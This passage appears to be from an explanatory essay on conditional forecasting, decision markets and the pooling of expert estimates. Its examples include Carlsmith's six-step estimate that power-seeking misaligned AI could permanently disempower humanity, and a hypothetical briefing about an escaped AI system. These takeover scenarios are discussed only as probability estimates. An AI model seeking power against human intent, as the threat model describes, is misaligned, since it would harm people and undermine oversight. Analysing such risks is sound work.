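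A promise to follow the prices doesn't remove the problem. Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* quotes a 2025 example from Dynomight involving two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Each coin has a market in tickets that pay $1 if it lands heads. A day before trading ends, the organiser reveals which kind of coin B is. When trading ends, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other.

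If coin B always lands heads, its price will rise after the announcement, and its tickets will pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser will flip coin A, and holders of coin B tickets will get their money back. Before the announcement, a ticket bought at price p is therefore worth

0.59 × $1 + 0.41 × p

which is more than p whenever p is below $1. At 90 cents, the buyer still expects to gain 5.9 cents. The conditional probability really is 100%, because the organiser flips coin B only if it always lands heads. But anyone choosing a coin before the announcement should choose coin A.

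Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, ran this market, and traders soon bid coin B up to about 90%.

### Replies to the coin example

One reply is that a decision-maker doesn't need an accurate price for every option, as long as the best one has the highest price when he decides. It did in Bailey's market, because everyone knew what coin B was by closing time. Following the prices there gives heads with probability 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × 0.6, or about 84%. Defenders of futarchy add that a trader can't rely on other people's knowledge if her own bid gives coin B the highest price.

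That protection is incomplete if the decision might come before the information. In another of Dynomight's examples, the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30 each day. He settles the markets at once if he draws a 1 and reveals the nature of coin B if he draws a 2, so either event is equally likely to come first. If traders expect coin B to have the higher price until then, its fair price satisfies

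p = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41p)

which gives about 74 cents. Half the time the organiser therefore flips coin B without knowing what it is. This costs only one percentage point compared with coin A. But the price of coin B would be the same if coin A had a 70% chance of heads, and the mistake would then cost 11 points.

Hanson accepts that both sets of prices are badly biased, but replies that the bias arises only if information arrives after traders set a price and before someone decides. An organiser can prevent this by announcing the time of the decision just beforehand and letting people with the decision-makers' information trade. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the organiser can run a new market before each possible decision time, with "wait" as a third option.

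Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* includes a case where a board knows exactly what the company would be worth with and without its chief executive, while traders know only the range of possibilities. The conditional price is then higher for keeping him, although on the traders' information the company would do better without him. Hanson had to search for that case, and in most of his other cases the bias doesn't change which choice has the higher price. The reversal therefore needs particular numbers, but his cases can't show how often real boards face them.

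The Manifold newsletter also considers the coin market artificial, because traders knew the exact odds, the organiser revealed a secret before the decision, and prices alone determined the result. The second feature is common in AI policy, where governments often wait for new evidence before they act. (In a later Manifold experiment, traders used conditional markets to choose moves in rock, paper, scissors and won 4–3, which they could easily have done by luck.)

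Randomising the decision removes the bias more reliably. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision-maker can do anything, including follow the prices. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and the decision-maker tosses a coin to decide. Since the toss reveals nothing about the world, the price of each ticket equals the causal probability. In the AI training pause example, traders who shared the forecaster's beliefs would price the risk at 7.2% with a pause and 10.8% without one, instead of 15.4% and 8.8%.

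*Decision Selection Bias* proposes randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a futarchy would otherwise accept, so that randomising never imposes a change the markets opposed. One reader asked whether the bets would then have to depend on the decision being random, and they would. If the markets favour 50 of 100 proposals, random rejection removes 2.5 of them on average, and the other 50 are rejected because the markets oppose them. Fewer than 5% of the rejections are then random, so a price conditional on rejection still mostly reflects the reasons for ordinary rejections. To avoid this, the bets have to be void unless the rejection was random.

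### When honest forecasts earn the most

The examples so far assume that traders can't influence the decision. A forecaster who can influence it may have a reason to lie. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever seems more likely to make a profit. The company pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast, but only for forecasts about the option it chooses.

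| | Previous forecast of profit | Last expert's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 |

If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and he earns zero points because he hasn't improved the wind forecast. If he says that wind has no chance of a profit, the company chooses solar, which he considers the worse investment, and he earns an expected 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

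As Chen and colleagues recount, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem in 2010 and showed that no scoring rule can fix it if a company always takes the best-looking option. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues proved more generally in 2011 that a decision market can make honesty the uniquely best policy for each forecast if and only if every option has a positive probability of being chosen, whatever the final forecasts are.

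The condition is necessary because nobody can check a forecast about an option that the company will never take. It is sufficient because the company can divide each score by the probability of the option it took. If it takes option a with probability d, and the ordinary expected score for the forecast about a is s, that forecast contributes

d × (s / d) = s

The d cancels, so the expert can't gain by changing it. His expected total is the same as if each option had its own market that always paid out.

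Suppose the company takes the better-looking option 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. An honest expert now expects a score of 2/9, or about 0.22, because his solar forecast is rarely scored but gets 20 times the usual weight when it is. If he lies about wind, he still expects 0.22 for solar but loses 0.32 for the false wind forecast. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for all the questions if any of them might be marked and those less likely to be marked count for more.

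Dynomight's proposal for reweighting bets works the same way. When the final price is low, the decision-maker acts only one time in ten, but the stakes are ten times as large.

To give experts a reason to forecast honestly, the company must sometimes take an option that looks worse. The less often it does this, the more it may have to pay. If it takes an option with a probability of 1%, for example, it multiplies the score by 100. Chen and colleagues prove that the worst possible loss has no limit if the probability of some option can come arbitrarily close to zero. The result also assumes that experts don't mind risk, have no stake in the decision, and consider only the payment for their current forecast. Someone who can trade again later might still mislead the others first and profit by correcting them.

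The company can avoid randomising if it wants less than a full set of honest public forecasts. For example, it can ask one expert which option to take and pay them a share of the resulting profit, which gives the expert a reason to name the most profitable option. This supports the defenders' claim that good choices don't require accurate prices for everything. The theorem in *Decision Markets* also assumes that experts see one another's forecasts. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that, under certain technical conditions, a fixed rule can work when experts answer simultaneously. No expert can be sure which option the combined answers will favour, so each has a reason to forecast carefully for every option.

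### A vote on an AI pause

Suppose Congress may vote in 2028 on a year-long pause in training frontier AI models. Traders who share the earlier forecaster's beliefs bet on whether a catastrophe will happen by 2040. A year before the vote, the conditional prices are the misleading 15.4% and 8.8%.

Congress won't decide at random whether to pause a major industry, and it is unlikely to commit to following market prices. A 1% chance of a random pause would also multiply the payments by as much as 100. A regulator could randomise something smaller, such as which new models get an extra month of testing, and score forecasts of the incidents reported in the following year. The results would be useful evidence about testing, but they wouldn't settle whether a pause prevents catastrophes.

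A more practical remedy is for the organiser to open the market on the morning of the vote and refund all bets if the vote doesn't take place that day. By then, everyone knows whether there has been a warning incident. If there has been one, the prices are 20% with a pause and 30% without. If there hasn't, they are 4% with a pause and 6% without. In both cases the prices correctly favour the pause.

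This works only if legislators vote on public information. If they have had a secret briefing about an escaped AI system, a vote for the pause will again be evidence that the system is dangerous, and traders will raise the price of a bet on catastrophe given a pause. Hanson would let people who know about the briefing trade, but officials who did so might well break the law.

Dynomight mentions another of Hanson's ideas, letting bets stand only if an election is nearly tied, so that luck decides the winner. The same rule could apply to a pause that passes or fails by one or two votes. But few bills come that close, and a pause that barely passes might be weaker or shorter than one with wide support. For a national AI policy, the best available design is probably a market just before the vote, with separate conditions for anything important that is still unknown.

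### What can be scored before 2050

Even with a well-timed market, the forecaster waits until 2040 for her score, and many AI questions have conditions with deadlines in 2050 or 2100. One substitute is an indicator that resolves sooner, like the Forecasting Research Institute's questions for 2030. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 8%. She gives a serious AI accident by 2030 a 20% chance and says an accident would raise her estimate of the risk to 16%. By the total probability check, she should lower her estimate to 6% if no accident happens.

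In 2030 the organiser can score the 20% forecast of an accident. She can also check whether the forecaster moves to 16% or 6% as promised, allowing for any other news. But neither test shows whether 16% was a good estimate of the risk after an accident, because someone who is excellent at predicting accidents over four years may still judge poorly what they mean for the rest of the century.

The other substitute is to score forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. An organiser could ask in 2026 what a panel will say in 2030 about the risk of catastrophe given AGI by 2050, then pay forecasters in 2030 according to how close they came to the panel's answer. She could also run a market that has some chance of ending after each forecast, and pay earlier participants according to how well they predicted the final forecast. The last forecaster should know the most, having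 seen everyone else's answers. With either method, the organiser doesn't have to wait to see whether the condition occurs, so she can score both branches of a pair, and forecasters can earn the full reward even when the condition is unlikely.

In a market of this kind, a forecaster does best to report her own probability if she expects everyone else to report theirs, but to repeat a familiar figure if she expects the others to repeat it. Suppose she believes the risk is 15% but is sure that the panel will say 5%. Her quadratic penalty would be 0.01 if she entered 15% and zero if she entered 5%. The organiser can reduce the temptation to enter 5% by choosing a panel that will have better evidence than the forecasters have now, and by asking separately for each forecaster's own probability. But the organiser can't pay forecasters for the accuracy of that second answer until the condition has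 come true and the outcome is known.

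## Combining conditional forecasts from several experts or several steps

Few AI questions resolve soon enough for scores to show which forecaster to trust, so organisers usually combine everyone's answers into one figure. With a conditional forecast, they can average at different points in the calculation, and the results can differ widely.

### Two experts, two averages

Suppose the condition is AGI by 2040 and the outcome is a catastrophe by 2100. Expert A puts the probability of the condition at 80% and the probability of the outcome given the condition at 10%. Expert B puts them at 10% and 60%. The average of their conditional forecasts is (10% + 60%)/2, or 35%.

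The organiser could instead average the experts' joint distributions and then apply the ratio formula to the result.

| | AGI and catastrophe | AGI, no catastrophe | No AGI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 8% | 72% | 20% |
| Expert B | 6% | 4% | 90% |
| Average | 7% | 38% | 55% |

The group now gives AGI a probability of 45%, and its conditional forecast is 0.07/0.45, or 15.6%.

Neither calculation contains a mistake. If expert i has weight wᵢ and probabilities Pᵢ, averaging first and conditioning afterwards gives

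P(Y|C) = Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(C) Pᵢ(Y|C) / Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(C)

This is still an average of the experts' conditional forecasts, but it multiplies each expert's weight by the probability she gave the condition. A therefore gets 8/9 of the total weight and B gets 1/9. The two methods agree if the experts all give the same P(C) or all give the same P(Y|C), but in general linear averaging and conditioning do not commute, meaning that their order affects the result.

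Averaged forecasts can therefore be inconsistent even when each expert's forecasts are consistent. A report that averages the answers to each question will give 45% for AGI, 7% for AGI and a catastrophe, and 35% for a catastrophe given AGI. But the first and third figures imply that the probability of AGI and a catastrophe is about 16%, not 7%. Sending the questions back to the experts wouldn't help, because their own answers are already consistent.

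The same problem can appear over time. Suppose the organiser publishes 15.6% and AGI then arrives. If the experts learn nothing else, A now forecasts a 10% chance of catastrophe and B forecasts 60%, which gives a simple average of 35%. AGI's arrival has more than doubled the published risk, even though the earlier forecast already assumed that AGI would arrive.

### What each average means

The 15.6% is the right answer for someone who thinks A and B are equally likely to be right about everything, and who then learns that AGI has arrived. A considered this eight times as likely as B did, so by Bayes' rule the odds that A is right rather than B rise from 1:1 to 8:1. Giving A's 10% a weight of 8/9 and B's 60% a weight of 1/9 produces 15.6%. This makes sense if being right about when AGI arrives is a sign of being right about how dangerous it is.

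Often it isn't. If A designs computer chips and B studies industrial accidents, early AGI reflects well on A's knowledge of chips but says little about who understands accidents. The organiser should then keep the weights equal and use 35%. Equal weights also suit the causal reading, provided both experts answered on that reading. When a government imposes a pause by lottery, the pause is no evidence in favour of the expert who expected one. (If A and B differ only over the route to AGI, as Ruth and Greg did, separate questions about the routes will be more useful than either average.)

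### Geometric pooling

Geometric pooling is the standard way to get a result that doesn't depend on the order. For each possible outcome, the organiser multiplies the two experts' probabilities and takes the square root, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Before rescaling, "AGI and catastrophe" has a value of √(0.08 × 0.06), or 0.069, and "AGI, no catastrophe" has a value of √(0.72 × 0.04), or 0.170. The conditional forecast is 0.069/(0.069 + 0.170), or 29%.

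Pooling the conditional forecasts directly also gives 29%, since √(0.1 × 0.6) is 0.245, √(0.9 × 0.4) is 0.6, and 0.245/(0.245 + 0.6) is 29%. The answers match because conditioning on AGI divides all of A's remaining probabilities by 0.8 and all of B's by 0.1, which changes every pooled number by the same factor, and that factor cancels in the rescaling. If AGI arrives and nobody learns anything else, the group's forecast stays at 29%.

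The drawback of this consistency is that an expert who gives a probability near zero can almost determine the result alone. If A had put the risk at 0.01% instead of 10%, the pooled figure would be 1.2%, while the ordinary average would be 30%. If A had said zero, the pooled figure would be zero whatever B thought.

The result also depends on how finely the organiser divides the outcomes. Suppose she splits "no catastrophe" into prosperity and stagnation. Given AGI, A assigns these 85% and 5%, and B assigns them 10% and 30%. The pooled risk of catastrophe rises from 29% to 37%, although neither expert has changed her estimate of it. An ordinary average would stay the same. Statisticians have proved that, under mild assumptions, a pooling rule can be unaffected by such subdivisions and also commute with conditioning only if it always uses the same single expert's forecast.

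A also gets no extra weight under geometric pooling for having expected AGI. An organiser who thinks A's success should count will want a figure closer to 15.6%.

The same four answers have now produced group forecasts of 15.6%, 29% and 35%, because the group's conditional forecast depends on the pooling rule even when each expert's is fixed. The organiser should choose the rule before seeing the answers, and should publish each expert's P(C) alongside their P(Y|C). Readers who have only a group average, such as those of the conditional trees study, can't work out what another rule would have given.

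### Carlsmith's six steps

A single forecaster who multiplies several conditional forecasts also has to keep track of their base distributions. In 2021, Carlsmith multiplied conditional forecasts about what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best people at some tasks that confer power, such as hacking or scientific research. These systems also make plans and understand what gaining power would let them do. In the table, "misaligned" means that the systems would seek power in ways people did not intend.

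| Step, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
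| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

These are Carlsmith's original figures, from before his 2022 revision. The multiplication follows from the ratio formula. For three steps,

P(S₁ and S₂ and S₃) = P(S₁) × P(S₂|S₁) × P(S₃|S₁ and S₂)

and each further step adds a factor conditional on everything before it. The formula is exact however closely the steps are related, provided each number really is conditional on all the earlier steps.

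Suppose a respondent accepts Carlsmith's numbers but forgets the third step when she answers the fourth. She imagines all the futures where people have strong reasons to build APS systems, including the 60% where aligned ones are not much harder to build. If she puts the chance of a trillion-dollar failure at 65% when alignment is hard and 10% when it isn't, her answer will be

0.65 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 32%

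Replacing 65% with 32% cuts the final product from 5.1% to 2.5%. She has counted the chance that alignment is easy twice, in the third step and the fourth.

Dropping a condition sometimes matters less. In a shorter version of the argument, Carlsmith leaves out the step about incentives and lowers the probability of the alignment step from 40% to 35%. He thinks a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive enough to use when incentives are weak. The total probability check then implies a 15% chance of the alignment step under weak incentives, because 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.35. Using 35% in the longer chain by mistake would lower its product only to 4.5%.

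A forecaster can test the product of her step probabilities by dividing it by the probability of the first step and asking whether she believes the result. Carlsmith's overall estimate was 5.1%, and he gave a 65% chance that APS systems would become feasible. Dividing the first number by the second gives 7.9%, which implied a 92% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe even if APS systems became feasible. He later wrote that he did not expect to feel that confident once such systems existed, and that 5% had been too low.

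### Whether long chains push estimates down

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the misuse of such chains the "multiple-stage fallacy". jefftk (2016) quotes and answers his complaints in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. The first is that some forecasters multiply unconditional probabilities. For example, suppose the sweets in a jar are all red, all green or all blue, with equal probability. The chance that the first five sweets are all blue is 1/3, because after one blue sweet the rest are certain to be blue. Someone who multiplies five factors of 1/3 gets 0.4%.

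Even people who know the rule may not revise their beliefs enough, because it is hard to be as surprised by an imagined event as by a real one. The statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages using his original view of Trump, instead of asking what he would believe after watching Trump win the earlier ones.

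Yudkowsky also thinks people prefer middling probabilities, which lets a sceptic drive the product down by listing more steps. If a forecaster never goes above 80% for any step, her final estimate can't exceed about 26% with six steps or 11% with ten. A chain of steps also leaves out other ways of reaching the same outcome.

Yudkowsky's other example was jefftk's own estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of people after death, would lead to their revival. jefftk replies that his numbers were conditional, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He concedes that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps vividly enough, and that his first version had so many "other" categories that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure. But he defends the method because listing steps makes people think about what could go wrong, and because businesses use it successfully to estimate how many people will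 complete a series of steps such as a purchase. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's reliability, because a shop can measure what share of customers who fill a basket go on to pay, whereas nobody has observed the later steps of an AI catastrophe.

Carlsmith anticipated most of these criticisms. He replies that a short argument has its own bias, because it can hide how many things must go right or wrong. His three-step version multiplies 65%, 35% and 20% to get 4.6%. This is slightly lower than the six-step result, even though dropping a requirement should not lower the estimate, but the difference is small enough to be rounding. He admits that the agreement is weak evidence, because he was already used to thinking in six steps. He also accepts that 5% is a lower bound, since someone without strong incentives might still build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. He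 would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk"* raises a deeper objection, about the outcome the steps lead to. Eli argues that the report forecasts whether humanity will avoid a catastrophe, when it could forecast whether humanity will reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. This choice may lower people's estimates of the risk. Suppose that reaching safety takes six successes and a forecaster gives each an 80% chance, given the earlier ones. Her chance of safety is then 26%, which leaves a 74% chance of never reaching it. Giving each step a middling probability lowers the estimated risk when the steps lead to catastrophe, but raises it when they lead to safety.

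*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes a related error, in which someone lists many routes to an outcome, slightly overestimates each and adds them up. Six routes at 20% each add up to an impossible 120%. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one is 74%, and if they all depend on the same cause, it may be only 20%. Listing necessary steps and listing sufficient routes can therefore both bias a forecast. A forecaster who tries both and also estimates the outcome directly can at least check whether her answer depends on how the question is framed.

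### A headline of 1.6%

An essay written for a 2022 contest on AI risk claimed that forecasters had overestimated the danger because they had neglected uncertainty about each step. It drew on a survey of 42 people from online forums, which used steps based on Carlsmith's but without the 2070 deadline. A computer picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The method came from a 2018 paper on why we see no alien civilisations.

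About half of the results were below 3%. Their ordinary, or arithmetic, mean was about 9.6%, but the essay's headline figure was 1.6%, which came from the geometric mean of the odds. (The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.)

Readers objected that a person who is unsure whether a risk is high or low should use the arithmetic mean. In the essay's results, 7.6% of the draws gave a risk above 35%. Those draws alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to that person's overall probability, so the total must be higher than 1.6%.

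Both methods are easier to test on a smaller example, in which a catastrophe requires two steps. A pessimist gives each step 90%, so her product is 81%, and an optimist gives each step 10%, so his product is 1%. The table shows the results of keeping each person's answers together and of mixing them as the essay did, along with the corresponding figures the essay reported for the survey.

| | Example, arithmetic mean | Example, geometric mean of odds | Survey, arithmetic mean | Survey, geometric mean of odds |
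|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's answers kept together | 41% | 17% | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed between people | 25% | 13% | 9.6% | 1.6% |

If a forecaster thinks the pessimist and the optimist are equally likely to be right about both steps, she should put the probability of catastrophe at 41%. Of 200 equally likely futures, 100 follow the pessimist's numbers and include 81 catastrophes, and 100 follow the optimist's and include one, for a total of 82 in 200. If she sold tickets that pay $1 in a catastrophe at the geometric price of 17 cents, she would expect to lose 24 cents on each.

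Mixing the answers makes sense only if the pessimist could be right about one step and the optimist about the other, with no connection between the two. The arithmetic mean is then 25%, the same as 50% × 50%, so her uncertainty about the steps has not lowered the product, contrary to the essay's main claim.

If the same person is right about both steps, multiplying 50% by 50% gives 25%, which is too low. Once the first step has happened, there is a 90% chance that the pessimist is the one who is right. The chance of the second step is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so the chance of both steps is 0.5 × 0.82, or 41%. Yudkowsky says people neglect this kind of updating, which is also why expert A got most of the weight after AGI arrived.

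In the survey, the choice of mean changes the result by a factor of six or more, while mixing the answers changes it by less than two, so the low headline figure comes mainly from the geometric mean. The geometric mean can be reasonable for combining the opinions of people with different evidence, and one reader cited two large comparisons of past forecasts in which it beat the arithmetic mean. But most of the 5,000 results did not represent any respondent's opinion, so for a geometric compromise between respondents it makes more sense to take the geometric mean of each person's own product, which gives 2.3%.

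The essay's author replied that any average matters less than the spread, and compared AI risk to a house with suspect wiring. If a bad electrician did the work, the chance of a fire is 50% a year, and if someone else did, it is 1%. An insurer who doesn't know who did the wiring should still charge for the average risk, but the owner should first find out who did it. In the survey, answers about whether a misaligned system could disempower humanity once it began seeking power were among those that best separated low-risk from high-risk results. Respondents who didn't consider themselves experts gave people roughly even odds of stopping such a system, while self-described experts gave them about one chance in four.
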